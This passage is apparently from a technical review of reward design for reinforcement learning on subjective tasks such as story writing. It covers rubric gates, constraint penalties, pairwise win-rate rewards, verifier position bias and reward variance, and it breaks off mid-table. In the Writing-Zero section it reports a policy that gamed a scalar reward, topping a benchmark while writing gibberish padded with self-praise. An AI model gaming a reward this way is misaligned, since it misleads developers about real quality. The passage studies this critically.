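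The method also spreads out scores that bunch together. If three responses score 0.91, 0.93 and 0.99 on a criterion and all are above the pass threshold, their new scores are 0.5, 0.625 and 1. This helps if the small differences are real. If they are noise, the method amplifies it, just as dividing by a small standard deviation does.

Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on three datasets and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The average was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with their reward than with one that checked only the final answer. The comparison covers the whole method, so it does not isolate the effect of the gate. The tasks were also mostly questions about charts, documents and diagrams that had right answers.

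### All-or-nothing constraints in creative writing

In creative writing, some requirements may deserve no partial credit. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with "X" and have no more than 15 words. They argue that meeting only some of a client's constraints is as useless as meeting none. In their method, a language model lists the constraints in each prompt and checks the response against them, and the response fails if it breaks any one. They trained a separate scalar reward model on 200,000 human-labelled pairs to score the quality of the writing.

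Instead of setting a failed response's reward to zero, they subtract a penalty $\delta$ that is large enough to put every failed response below the group average. For $n$ responses, of which $k$ fail, the condition is

$$\delta \geq \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest quality score among the failed responses and $\gamma$ is the minimum distance below the new average. Suppose three slogans score 8, 7 and 4 for quality, and the best one is too long. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 4, 7 and 4. The long slogan's advantage changes from +0.98 to −0.71, and that of the slogan that scored 7 rises from +0.39 to +1.41.

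All failed responses lose the same amount, so the better-written ones among them still rank above the worse ones. This reward gives more distinct scores than one that sets every failure to zero. If every response fails, the denominator is zero, and Liao and colleagues discard the group.

This reward was compared with simpler ones on Qwen2.5-32B. WriteEval is a set of mostly Chinese writing tasks, scored by the share of responses that a language model preferred to a strong reference response chosen by human experts. IFEval tests compliance with instructions such as word limits.

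| Reward | WriteEval (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.9 | 83.4 |
| Writing quality only | 8.0 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 1.2 | 82.8 |
| Average of quality and constraints | 6.4 | 84.0 |
| RLMR without filtering groups | 9.3 | 87.1 |
| RLMR | 11.6 | 86.7 |

Training on constraints alone made the writing much worse, while training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions. The penalty did better than the average reward on both tests, even without filtering. But the average reward used the same all-or-nothing constraint check, so the results don't show whether partial credit would have done worse. Human judges compared 200 responses from RLMR with those from the average reward and preferred RLMR's in 33.5% of cases, with ties allowed. The abstract's win rate of 72.75% does not match this or the paper's other human comparison.

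An all-or-nothing check also compounds the verifier's mistakes. If a slogan meets all five of its constraints and the verifier has an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, the slogan will pass only 77% of the time.

### What a list can miss

A story can meet every criterion on a list and still be dull. Motwani and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric can also miss improvements. When Claude 4.5 Opus graded stories on Creative Writing v3 using a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original (40.0 against 40.8), but when Claude compared the two models' stories directly, it preferred the trained model's 59.2% of the time. That preference could reflect a real improvement that the rubric left out, or something that doesn't make a story better.

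Having the verifier give one overall score with the rubric in front of it partly solves the problem, since it can consider how the parts work together. But the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used tells the verifier to base its score on how well the response satisfies the rubric, so a verifier that follows the prompt closely would still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Searching for gaps in the rubric, as Rubricon does, works only if the reviewer can put the missing quality into words.

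*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from good examples. In its method, RLVRR, a language model picks out the key points of a reference response and a few keywords for each. The model also writes short programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting. During training, simple code calculates the reward without running a verifier.

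For each key point, the code finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both responses, then divides its length by the number of keywords in whichever response has more. If the reference for a short story has "storm, lighthouse, letter, brother" and the new story has "lighthouse, storm, letter", the longest shared series has two words, such as "storm, letter", so the score is 2/4. The content reward is the average over key points of the best score each one gets against three references. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

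Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 open-ended instructions with several rewards. Training with RLVRR gave an average score of 39.8 over five instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 37.3 for a scalar reward model and 37.2 for a rubric judge. Training by imitation on 100,000 reference responses gave 38.5, only 1.3 points below RLVRR. RLVRR led the rubric judge by 3.9 and 5.1 points on the two tests of detailed instructions, but by only about two points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which compare the general quality of responses.

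These results apply best to tasks where good responses share much of their content. An excellent story about a bakery would get almost no credit for content if all three references were about a lighthouse. Jiang and colleagues argue that the keywords also capture tone indirectly, but a story in a completely different tone could use the same keywords in the same order.

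## Are comparisons better than scores for subjective tasks?

A reader who can't decide whether a story deserves a 7 or an 8 may still be sure that it is better than another one. This is the main argument for having a verifier compare responses rather than score them. Nobody has to define what a 7 means or list everything that makes a story good. But GRPO needs a number for each response, so a developer has to turn the verifier's choices between pairs into rewards.

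### From choices to rewards

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained models to write, mostly in Chinese, by comparing each response with one other from its own group. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), draws one response at random as the reference, and the verifier compares the rest of the group with it. The verifier scores both responses in a pair, but only the order of the two scores counts:

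$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_i = R_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference. BRPO uses the result as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues, who described the illusory advantage, instead have a verifier compare every pair of images in a group. The reward for image $i$ is its win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

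$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the verifier ranks image $i$ above image $j$, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates advantages from the win rates in the usual way.

Whole-number scores rounded the four stories' true qualities of 6.2, 6.6, 7.4 and 7.8 to 6, 7, 7 and 8. A verifier that always chose the better story would give them win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The comparisons recover the difference between the middle two stories that rounding removed. Under BRPO, the rewards depend on which story is drawn as the reference. If it is the second story, the third and fourth both get +1, but if it is the third, only the fourth does.

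Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, use a variant of the first design that draws a separate opponent for each response. The designs differ greatly in cost for a group of eight:

| Design | Judgements at $G = 8$ | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each response | 8 | Depends on the scale |
| One shared reference | 7 | 2 |
| A separate opponent for each response | 8 | 2 |
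| Every pair, once | 28 | 8 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 15 |

If each response is compared with its own randomly drawn opponent, the results can rank responses in the wrong order even when every verdict is right. In a group of eight, the fourth-best response has a three-in-seven chance of facing a better opponent, and the fifth-best has the same chance of facing a worse one. The fourth-best therefore loses while the fifth-best wins about 18% of the time. Comparing every response with the same reference avoids this, but if the reference is very good or very bad, nearly all the other responses get the same reward.

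Jia and colleagues discard such lopsided groups. BRPO drops a prompt if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 responses have the same reward. This filter is wasteful when the verifier is good. If a verifier ranked 16 stories without a mistake, the filter would discard the group whenever the reference was among the best four or the worst three, or 44% of the time (counting the reference itself as −1, as the formula does). If the stories were equally good and every verdict were random, it would discard only about 2% of groups. The filter removes groups with a badly placed reference, but it hardly touches groups that contain nothing except noise.

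### Training a verifier to compare

The verifier in *Writing-Zero* started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Jia and colleagues had about 200,000 pairs of responses with a known preference, 30,000 of them for writing tasks. They used a scalar reward model to pick about 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred response scored high and well above the other.

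They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of these pairs, each in both orders. For each pair, Claude wrote principles suited to the request, a critique, and two scores between 0 and 10. It gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, although the preferred response came first in exactly half of the prompts. This tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt is called position bias. Jia and colleagues kept the 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned the verifier on those critiques.

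The fine-tuned verifier had the opposite bias and favoured the second response. Jia and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A correct verdict earned less if the two scores were less than two points apart, so a lead of half a point earned a quarter of the reward. They also adjusted the advantages to counter position bias. If the verifier chose the first response 60% of the time in a batch, correct choices of the first response counted for 0.8 and correct choices of the second for 1.2. The share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50% during training, and the adjustment made it vary less from batch to batch.

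A verifier that ignored quality could choose the first response in half of the pairs, so a share of 50% doesn't prove that position has stopped mattering. A stricter test is to swap the two responses and count how often the verifier still picks the same one.

Position bias affects the two designs differently. Suppose a verifier chooses the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time. If BRPO always put the reference second, equally good stories would get an average advantage of +0.2, so training would make everything the policy wrote slightly more likely. GRPO would remove that shift by subtracting the group's mean. With win rates, always putting the earlier story in the list first would give the first of eight equally good stories an average win rate of 0.6 and the last one 0.4. Because the list order is arbitrary, this effect averages out over many groups, but it can still determine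 which story wins in a particular group.

Jia and colleagues stopped training the verifier before its accuracy had levelled off. The program discarded pairs that the verifier judged correctly every time or wrongly every time. Late in training this removed more than 95% of pairs, so the program had to try at least 20 for each one it could use.

### A less accurate verifier trained the better writer

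On a set of creative writing pairs, the finished verifier agreed with the known preference 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a scalar reward model that Jia and colleagues had trained on all 200,000 pairs. On everyday texts, such as messages to friends, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. Both models were far from perfect, but the scalar model was clearly better. (Claude, which had supplied the critiques, managed only 53.0% and 46.8%.)

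The ranking reversed when they used the two models as rewards. They trained one policy with the scalar model and ordinary GRPO, and another with the comparing verifier and BRPO. They started first from the untrained base model, and then from an in-house model that had already learned from example responses.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar rewards and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
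| Base model, comparisons and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| In-house model, scalar rewards and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| In-house model, comparisons and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently. The base model trained with scalar rewards scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a language model. Yet Jia and colleagues report that its responses had become largely unreadable gibberish. The responses were also 45% longer on average than Writing-Zero's, and the passages explaining the merits of the model's own work were seven times as long.

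The in-house test is therefore the more believable of the two, but its scores come from a reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on preferences for the same 211 test requests. They say that these scores correlate strongly with human judgements, but the reward model rated the model that produced gibberish well above the untrained base model.

The human ratings cover only Writing-R1, the model with the easier start, so they provide no evidence about the large gap between 3.84 and 2.83. Across 166 requests, raters found Writing-R1's response better than the in-house model's on 47, about the same on 106 and worse on 13, which is a clear improvement. Against the model trained with scalar rewards, the counts were 28, 120 and 18. If those two models were equally good, a split between better and worse at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

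The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the verifier and the algorithm changed together. BRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it can't inflate small differences between scalar scores as GRPO does. A run that used the scalar model to choose the winner of each BRPO comparison would have helped to separate their effects. The scalar model's bias towards length and self-praise could also explain the failure.

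### Why two levels were enough

BRPO's reward has only two values, like the pass/fail rewards that caused so many ties. Its success is evidence against any general claim that coarse rewards fail.

One difference is that a fixed pass mark can become too easy as the policy improves, whereas BRPO's reference improves with the policy. The random draw also lets finer differences through on average. With one verdict per comparison, a story that would beat a share $w$ of the policy's other stories has an expected reward of

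$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2w - 1$$

before any filtering. A story that would beat 70% of them earns +0.4 on average, and one that would beat 60% earns +0.2, although neither ever receives anything except +1 or −1. The policy rarely writes the same story twice, but it does repeat habits of plot and style, and training can average over those. Noise helped repeated whole-number scores to recover fractions of a point in the same way.

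The drawback is a very noisy signal. If the verifier's accuracy of 57.5% carried over to training, the better of two stories would receive an average reward of only +0.15 and the worse one −0.15.

Jia and colleagues also tried two verdicts per comparison, giving +1 if both favoured the response and −1 otherwise. This hardly changed the results (3.86 on the in-house test and 8.35 on WritingBench). The rule penalises responses in close comparisons. If two stories are equally good and the verdicts are independent, a story wins both only a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is −0.5. They leave open whether a split verdict should count as zero instead.

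Two-valued verdicts also worked for Wei and colleagues. They trained their verifier on about 49,000 preference pairs, swapping the order of the responses half the time, to write criteria for each request and then choose response A or B. A win earns +2 and a loss −2. A long piece without a plan, or a short piece with one, also loses 5 points, and a piece of the wrong length loses up to 5 more. A long story that wins its comparison but has no plan therefore scores −3, less than the −2 for a planned story that loses.

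Their eight-billion-parameter model improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and the share of its short Chinese greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. These gains are large, but they are measured against the same model before training, so scores might have worked as well. Some of the improvement also probably came from the penalties. WritingBench is also the benchmark on which Jia and colleagues' unreadable model scored highest.

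### Win rates for images

The image experiments by Wang and colleagues separate the causes better, because one run changes only the form of the reward. That run converts the same UnifiedReward scores as before into win rates, with the higher-scoring image winning each pair. Another run takes its win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a verifier that looks at two images together and reasons in writing before it chooses. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts, while ImageReward estimates how much people would like them.

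| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| Scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| Same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Converting the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the new verifier, which, unlike the old one, compares images and reasons before judging, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Wang and colleagues call the switch to relative rewards the key stabilising factor because the converted scores alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is better evidence for their claim than the benchmark scores are.

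The direct comparisons helped most with qualities that can be judged right or wrong. The UniGenBench score for text inside images rose from 34.4 to 47.1, and the score for logical relationships rose from 32.1 to 44.1. The score for style, which is more a matter of taste, rose only from 86.1 to 88.4, although it had less room to improve.

The extra judgements took a manageable amount of time because the verifier could process many pairs in parallel. The time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16. Random mistakes also did little harm. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. This experiment doesn't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

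### When the responses are equally good

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help partly because they spread out more than scores do. But a wider spread can't help by itself, because GRPO divides by the spread when it computes advantages. If eight stories score 7.00, 7.01, and so on up to 7.07, the best one gets an advantage of +1.53 whether GRPO uses the scores or the win rates.

Win rates limit the effect of an outlier. If one story in a group of eight scores far above the rest, and the other seven scores differ slightly, its advantage can be close to +2.65 when calculated from scores but only +1.53 when calculated from win rates. This may be why converting the scores to win rates reduced the dark style. An unusually dark image with a very high score could still win every comparison, but the size of its lead no longer affected its advantage.

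If all eight stories are equally good but the verifier has to choose a winner each time, each of the 28 comparisons is a coin toss. The variance in wins per story within the group then averages 1.75, compared with 5.25 for a group that the verifier ranks correctly. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so training updates the model as strongly on random results as on a correct ranking. Comparisons therefore don't remove the problem of meaningless gaps.

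Leaving out the division helps, though less than it can with scores. The expected squared advantages in the random group, relative to those in the correctly ranked one, are

$$\frac{(G-1)/4}{(G^2-1)/12} = \frac{3}{G+1}$$

This is one-third for a group of eight and 18% for a group of 16. With decimal scores, removing the division meant that a group of equally good stories could have almost no effect. Forced choices lack this safeguard because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

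The effect is worse if the verifier breaks ties consistently. If it always chooses the longer of two equally good stories, the longest story wins all seven of its comparisons and the shortest loses all seven. A pointwise verifier with the same slight bias toward length might have given the longest story only an extra hundredth of a point.

Allowing the verifier to declare a tie, worth half a win, would give equally good stories equal rewards, but only if the verifier can recognise a tie. *Step 3.5 Flash* dropped its middle category because it was unreliable. The verifier could also judge each pair in both orders. If it always chose the first response, every story would then have a win rate of exactly one-half, and the group would tie. If its verdicts were random, the second judgement would halve the variance, reducing the one-third above to one-sixth.

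### What training pursues when rewards depend on the group

A story's win rate depends on the other stories in its group as well as on the story itself. An ordinary score doesn't, and the usual justification for subtracting the group's mean relies on that. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out what happens otherwise, for GRPO without the division. On average, the update favours response $y$ according to

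$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

where $\text{own}(y)$ is the reward that $y$ can expect, and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the total reward that the rest of its group can expect when $y$ is present. A response therefore gains by lowering the rewards of the others.

For win rates this turns out to be harmless. Each comparison has one winner, so the win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$. It follows that $\text{ext}(y) = G/2 - \text{own}(y)$, and the expression becomes

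$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(y) - \text{constant}$$

With eight responses, GRPO only multiplies the effect of the win rate by 8/7. The policy learns to write stories that beat its current ones, which is what the developer wants. But the average reward stays at 0.5 however much the stories improve, so the developer needs a separate test to see progress.

The same analysis implies that GRPO weakens rewards that encourage variety. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for each story's average difference from the others in its group. In a group of two, both stories get the same bonus, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. In a group of eight, the bonus keeps three-sevenths of its proper weight.

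In one of the paper's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model was trained on open-ended prompts, with two responses per prompt and a reward for both quality and variety. The average number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65. In a survey task, the model was rewarded for reproducing the range of human answers, but with groups of two responses it settled on the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

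The paper's remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. This kept 4.56 distinct answers in the first test and reduced the error to 0.08 in the second. But it would not work for win rates, because their average is 0.5 with or without any particular story, so every story would get zero credit. A developer who wanted both comparisons and variety would have to calculate the two parts separately.

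### Preferences that run in a circle

Comparisons can also contradict each other in a way that scores can't. Suppose a verifier prefers whichever story is better on at least two of three criteria, and three stories rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A | B | C |
| Style | B | C | A |
| Ending | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose story A beats story B on plot and ending, B beats story C on plot and style, and C beats A on style and ending. Each verdict is reasonable, but no story beats both of the others. In a training group of these three, each story wins one comparison and loses one, so they tie and the policy learns nothing from the group.

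If the policy writes some kinds of story more often than others, training does favour one kind, but which kind it favours keeps changing. Suppose a group has six stories like A, one like B and one like C, and two stories of the same kind are equally likely to win. The average win rate is then 0.50 for stories like A, 0.14 for the one like B and 0.86 for the one like C, so training moves the policy towards C. Once most stories resemble C, those like B win most often, and once most resemble B, those like A do. The policy could cycle through the three kinds indefinitely without improving by any fixed standard.

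*When Rewards Depend on the Group* gives the mathematical reason. The part of a pairwise reward that one response gains and the other loses produces a rotating update, which in general does not increase any single objective. This matters little if one kind of story beats all the others, because training still moves towards it.

Separate scores on these criteria would probably make A, B and C equal, which seems fair. A verifier that writes new principles for every pair, like Jia and colleagues', may be especially prone to circular preferences because it can emphasize plot in one comparison and style in the next.

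### The case for separate scores

*CE-RM* (Hu, He et al., 2026) argues that the popularity of comparisons helps explain why verifiers that do well on benchmarks often disappoint in training. It objects that judging every pair takes a lot of compute, and that verifiers often write their criteria after seeing the responses, so responses to the same request may be judged by different standards.

Their verifier writes criteria from the request alone and then scores each response separately against the same list. In a preliminary test, they had a large model, Qwen3-Max, score responses in three ways:

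| Benchmark | Responses per request | No stated criteria | Criteria for each response | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses increased. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the trend is encouraging for GRPO, which often uses groups of eight or more responses.

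The scale runs from 0 to 10 in half points. In early trials, Hu and colleagues found that steps of 0.1 often produced scores that the evidence in the critique didn't support. They trained the verifier on 5,700 preference pairs, without any human scores. For each list of criteria, the verifier scored the preferred and rejected responses twice each, and the list's reward was the share of the four possible pairings in which the preferred response scored higher. The training signal therefore still came from comparisons, but the finished verifier needs only one list and eight judgements to score a group of eight responses.

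The resulting model, CE-RM-4B, averaged 77.4 on five benchmarks. This rose to 80.2 when Hu and colleagues used the mean of four scores for each response. They also report that it improved policies more consistently than other verifiers with GRPO.

Their results include a more direct test of the two formats, using J1, a family of judges with both comparing and scoring versions. On PPE Correctness, comparing was more accurate for both the 70-billion-parameter judge (72.9% against 65.0%) and the eight-billion-parameter judge (59.2% against 53.8%). On JudgeBench, the larger judge reached 60.0% in both formats, while the smaller one did much better with scores (57.7% against 42.0%). Both benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, so these results are only weak evidence about judging stories.

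For fiction, the best evidence still comes from Motwani and colleagues. Switching from scores to comparisons helped them a great deal with stories but only a little with medical answers. For tasks like the medical one, eight scores against a shared list may well be more efficient than 28 comparisons.

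## How can a verifier be assessed when people disagree?

Benchmarks for verifiers usually report only how often the verifier picks the response that people preferred. A verifier used as a reward also needs to give the same verdict when it judges the same story again, and to produce scores that improve the particular policy trained on them.

A verifier can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a policy can learn slowly from a verifier that ranks every pair correctly but gives all the policy's stories almost the same score.

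### Repeating a judgement

The simplest test of repeatability is to score a group of stories twice and correlate the two sets of scores. With $q$ for quality, $b$ for bias and $\tau^2$ for the variance of the noise, as before, the correlation should be about

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q+b)}{\text{Var}(q+b)+\tau^2}$$

if rounding is negligible. In the earlier example with half a point of noise, the correlation would be 0.80 for the group with widely spread qualities and 0.04 for the tight group. The same verifier can therefore look dependable on a mixture of excellent and terrible stories and be close to random on eight stories by one policy. The test also can't detect bias, which raises the correlation because it recurs each time.

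Setting the verifier's temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely token every time, so it repeats its verdicts perfectly. This only hides the uncertainty, because a trivial change to the prompt may still reverse the verdict. For comparisons, swapping the order of the two stories is a better test of reliability.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how often a strong model fails this test. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Pro then judged each pair in both orders. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on about 1,400 pairs, or 35%. On a separate set of 500 pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 60.0% of the time. If its accuracy was the same on the first set, it was wrong in both orders on 15% of pairs and contradicted itself on 50%, as often as a judge that tossed a coin would.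 The estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. At 55%, Gemini would have contradicted itself on 40% of pairs.

### How much agreement is possible?

Suppose two readers judge the same pairs of stories independently and choose the same story 70% of the time. To find the best result a verifier could achieve, suppose also that each reader picks the majority's choice with the same probability $p$ in every pair. The two readers agree if both pick the majority's choice or both pick the other story, so

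$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.70 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.82$$

A verifier that always picked the majority's choice would match a single reader's choice about 82% of the time, while one that behaved like another reader would match it 70% of the time. A verifier with 75% accuracy would therefore predict a reader's choice better than another reader could.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. If readers are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, they still agree 70% of the time. But no verifier can beat chance on the evenly split pairs, so the ceiling is also 70%.

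| How often two readers agree | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard | Ceiling if readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

These ceilings apply when each label comes from one reader. If each label is instead the majority vote of three readers, the 82% ceiling rises to 91%, because a single odd opinion no longer decides the label. Benchmark builders can also raise the ceiling by discarding pairs on which people disagree, but this makes the benchmark easier than the task.

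### Verifiers on story benchmarks

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Reddit, where users post stories in answer to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs. In each pair, the preferred story has clearly more votes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. Fein and colleagues also balanced the lengths, because the preferred story was originally longer in 65% of pairs.

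*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark in which a verifier has to find the best of four stories. The table compares StoryRMB with LitBench and the screenwriters' 500 test pairs.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Chance | Best general-purpose model | Best verifier trained for stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73% | 78% |
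| Screenwriters' pairs | Professional screenwriters | 50% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 62.0% | 68.3% |
| StoryRMB | Language models and human annotators | 25% | GPT-4o, 66.3% | 75.0% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

StoryRMB's accuracy figures look low next to pairwise ones because picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. If the errors are normally distributed and the three rejected stories are equally good, GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to about 83% on pairs.

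How the labels were made also limits what a high score shows. For 624 of Xia and colleagues' prompts, four language models ranked four machine-written stories. Annotators ranked the stories themselves only in the 230 cases where the models' rankings differed strongly. In the other 394, they checked the models' ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. A common method of scoring stories with a language model picked the story labelled best 94% of the time when all four were machine-written, but only 54% of the time when the best one was written by a human. Xia and colleagues take the 94% as evidence that the method works for machine-written stories. It may equally show that language models' judgements match labels that came largely from language models. For the prompts with a human-written story, the annotators were unsure in 91 of 600 cases whether that story was the best. Xia and colleagues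 dropped those cases, which raised the highest accuracy a verifier could reach.

None of the scores in the table is reported with the rate at which two people agree on the same pair, so it is hard to tell how close the scores are to the highest that human disagreement allows. The two teams that used pairs also started with different expectations of how much readers agree. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research from 1982 in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry, while Li, Lei and colleagues cite recent studies that found low agreement on creative writing.

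The difference matters a great deal. Suppose a verifier picks the majority's choice in a share $m$ of pairs, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which readers dissent. Its accuracy $a$ against one reader is then $mp + (1-m)(1-p)$, which gives

$$m = \frac{a-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If two screenwriters agree on 70% of pairs, an accuracy of 68.3% means that the verifier picks the majority's choice in about 79% of pairs and predicts one screenwriter's choices nearly as well as another screenwriter would. If they agree on 90% of pairs, the same accuracy means that it picks the majority's choice in only about 70%, and another screenwriter would predict those choices much better than the verifier does.

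The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether a verifier should write a critique. On LitBench, a scalar reward model and a generative verifier that only printed "A" or "B" both reached 78%, while generative verifiers that wrote a critique before their verdict reached 72%. On the screenwriters' pairs, Li, Lei and colleagues' verifier wrote critiques and reached 68.3%, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model of the same size. Training may partly explain the difference. Fein and colleagues trained their verifiers to imitate critiques by GPT-4.1. Li, Lei and colleagues also began with imitation, which brought their verifier to 63.1%, but then used GRPO to reward critiques that led to the right verdict.

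A verifier that is accurate on a benchmark may be less accurate on a policy's own stories, which is a more serious concern for training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, then used their scalar model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. The pairs should have been easy to judge, but crowd-workers preferred the story the model ranked best only 56.4% of the time. Perhaps the model judged machine-written stories badly, or the workers disagreed so much with each other that no verifier could have done much better.

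### Why an accurate verifier can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy alone cannot determine how fast a policy improves. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning also depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy would write to one prompt:

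$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses to prompt $x$.

A simplified policy shows why this quantity matters. Suppose the policy chooses from a fixed list of stories and has one adjustable number for each, which makes that story more or less probable. A small increase in the number for story $y$ changes the average reward at the rate

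$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the story's probability and $\bar{r}$ is the current average reward. If all the likely stories score about the same, $r(y)-\bar{r}$ is close to zero for each of them, while $\pi(y)$ is close to zero for all the others. No adjustment then makes much difference.

A policy that starts in such a flat region might still escape quickly if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because the higher derivatives are small too. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

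$$t \geq C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of a response, the penalty for drift and the policy's network. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward that the developer cares about.

Suppose the policy writes the four stories with true qualities of 6.2, 6.6, 7.4 and 7.8 equally often. A verifier that scored them 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 would rank every pair correctly, but its reward variance would be 3,200 times smaller than that of the true qualities. The lower bound on training time would be about 15 times higher. Because this is only a lower bound, a large variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

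Razin and colleagues use the same idea to prove two further theorems for the simplified kind of policy. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward from which the policy learns as slowly as you like, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it learns much faster. The inaccurate reward gives one good response a high score and all the others much lower scores. It gets nearly every other comparison wrong, but that hardly matters once the policy has learned to write the good response.

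According to the other theorem, the best reward can depend on the policy. Suppose one verifier rewards only excellent mysteries and another only excellent romances. A policy that occasionally writes an excellent mystery but never a good romance can learn quickly from the first verifier and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that occasionally writes an excellent romance but never a good mystery, so a ranking of verifiers that ignores the policy can't be right for both.

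### Does this happen in practice?

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards. For a known standard, they used an existing scalar reward model as the true reward and relabelled all the preference data with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. All the rewards were on a common scale. The table shows three of the trained models and both versions of the true reward.

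| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
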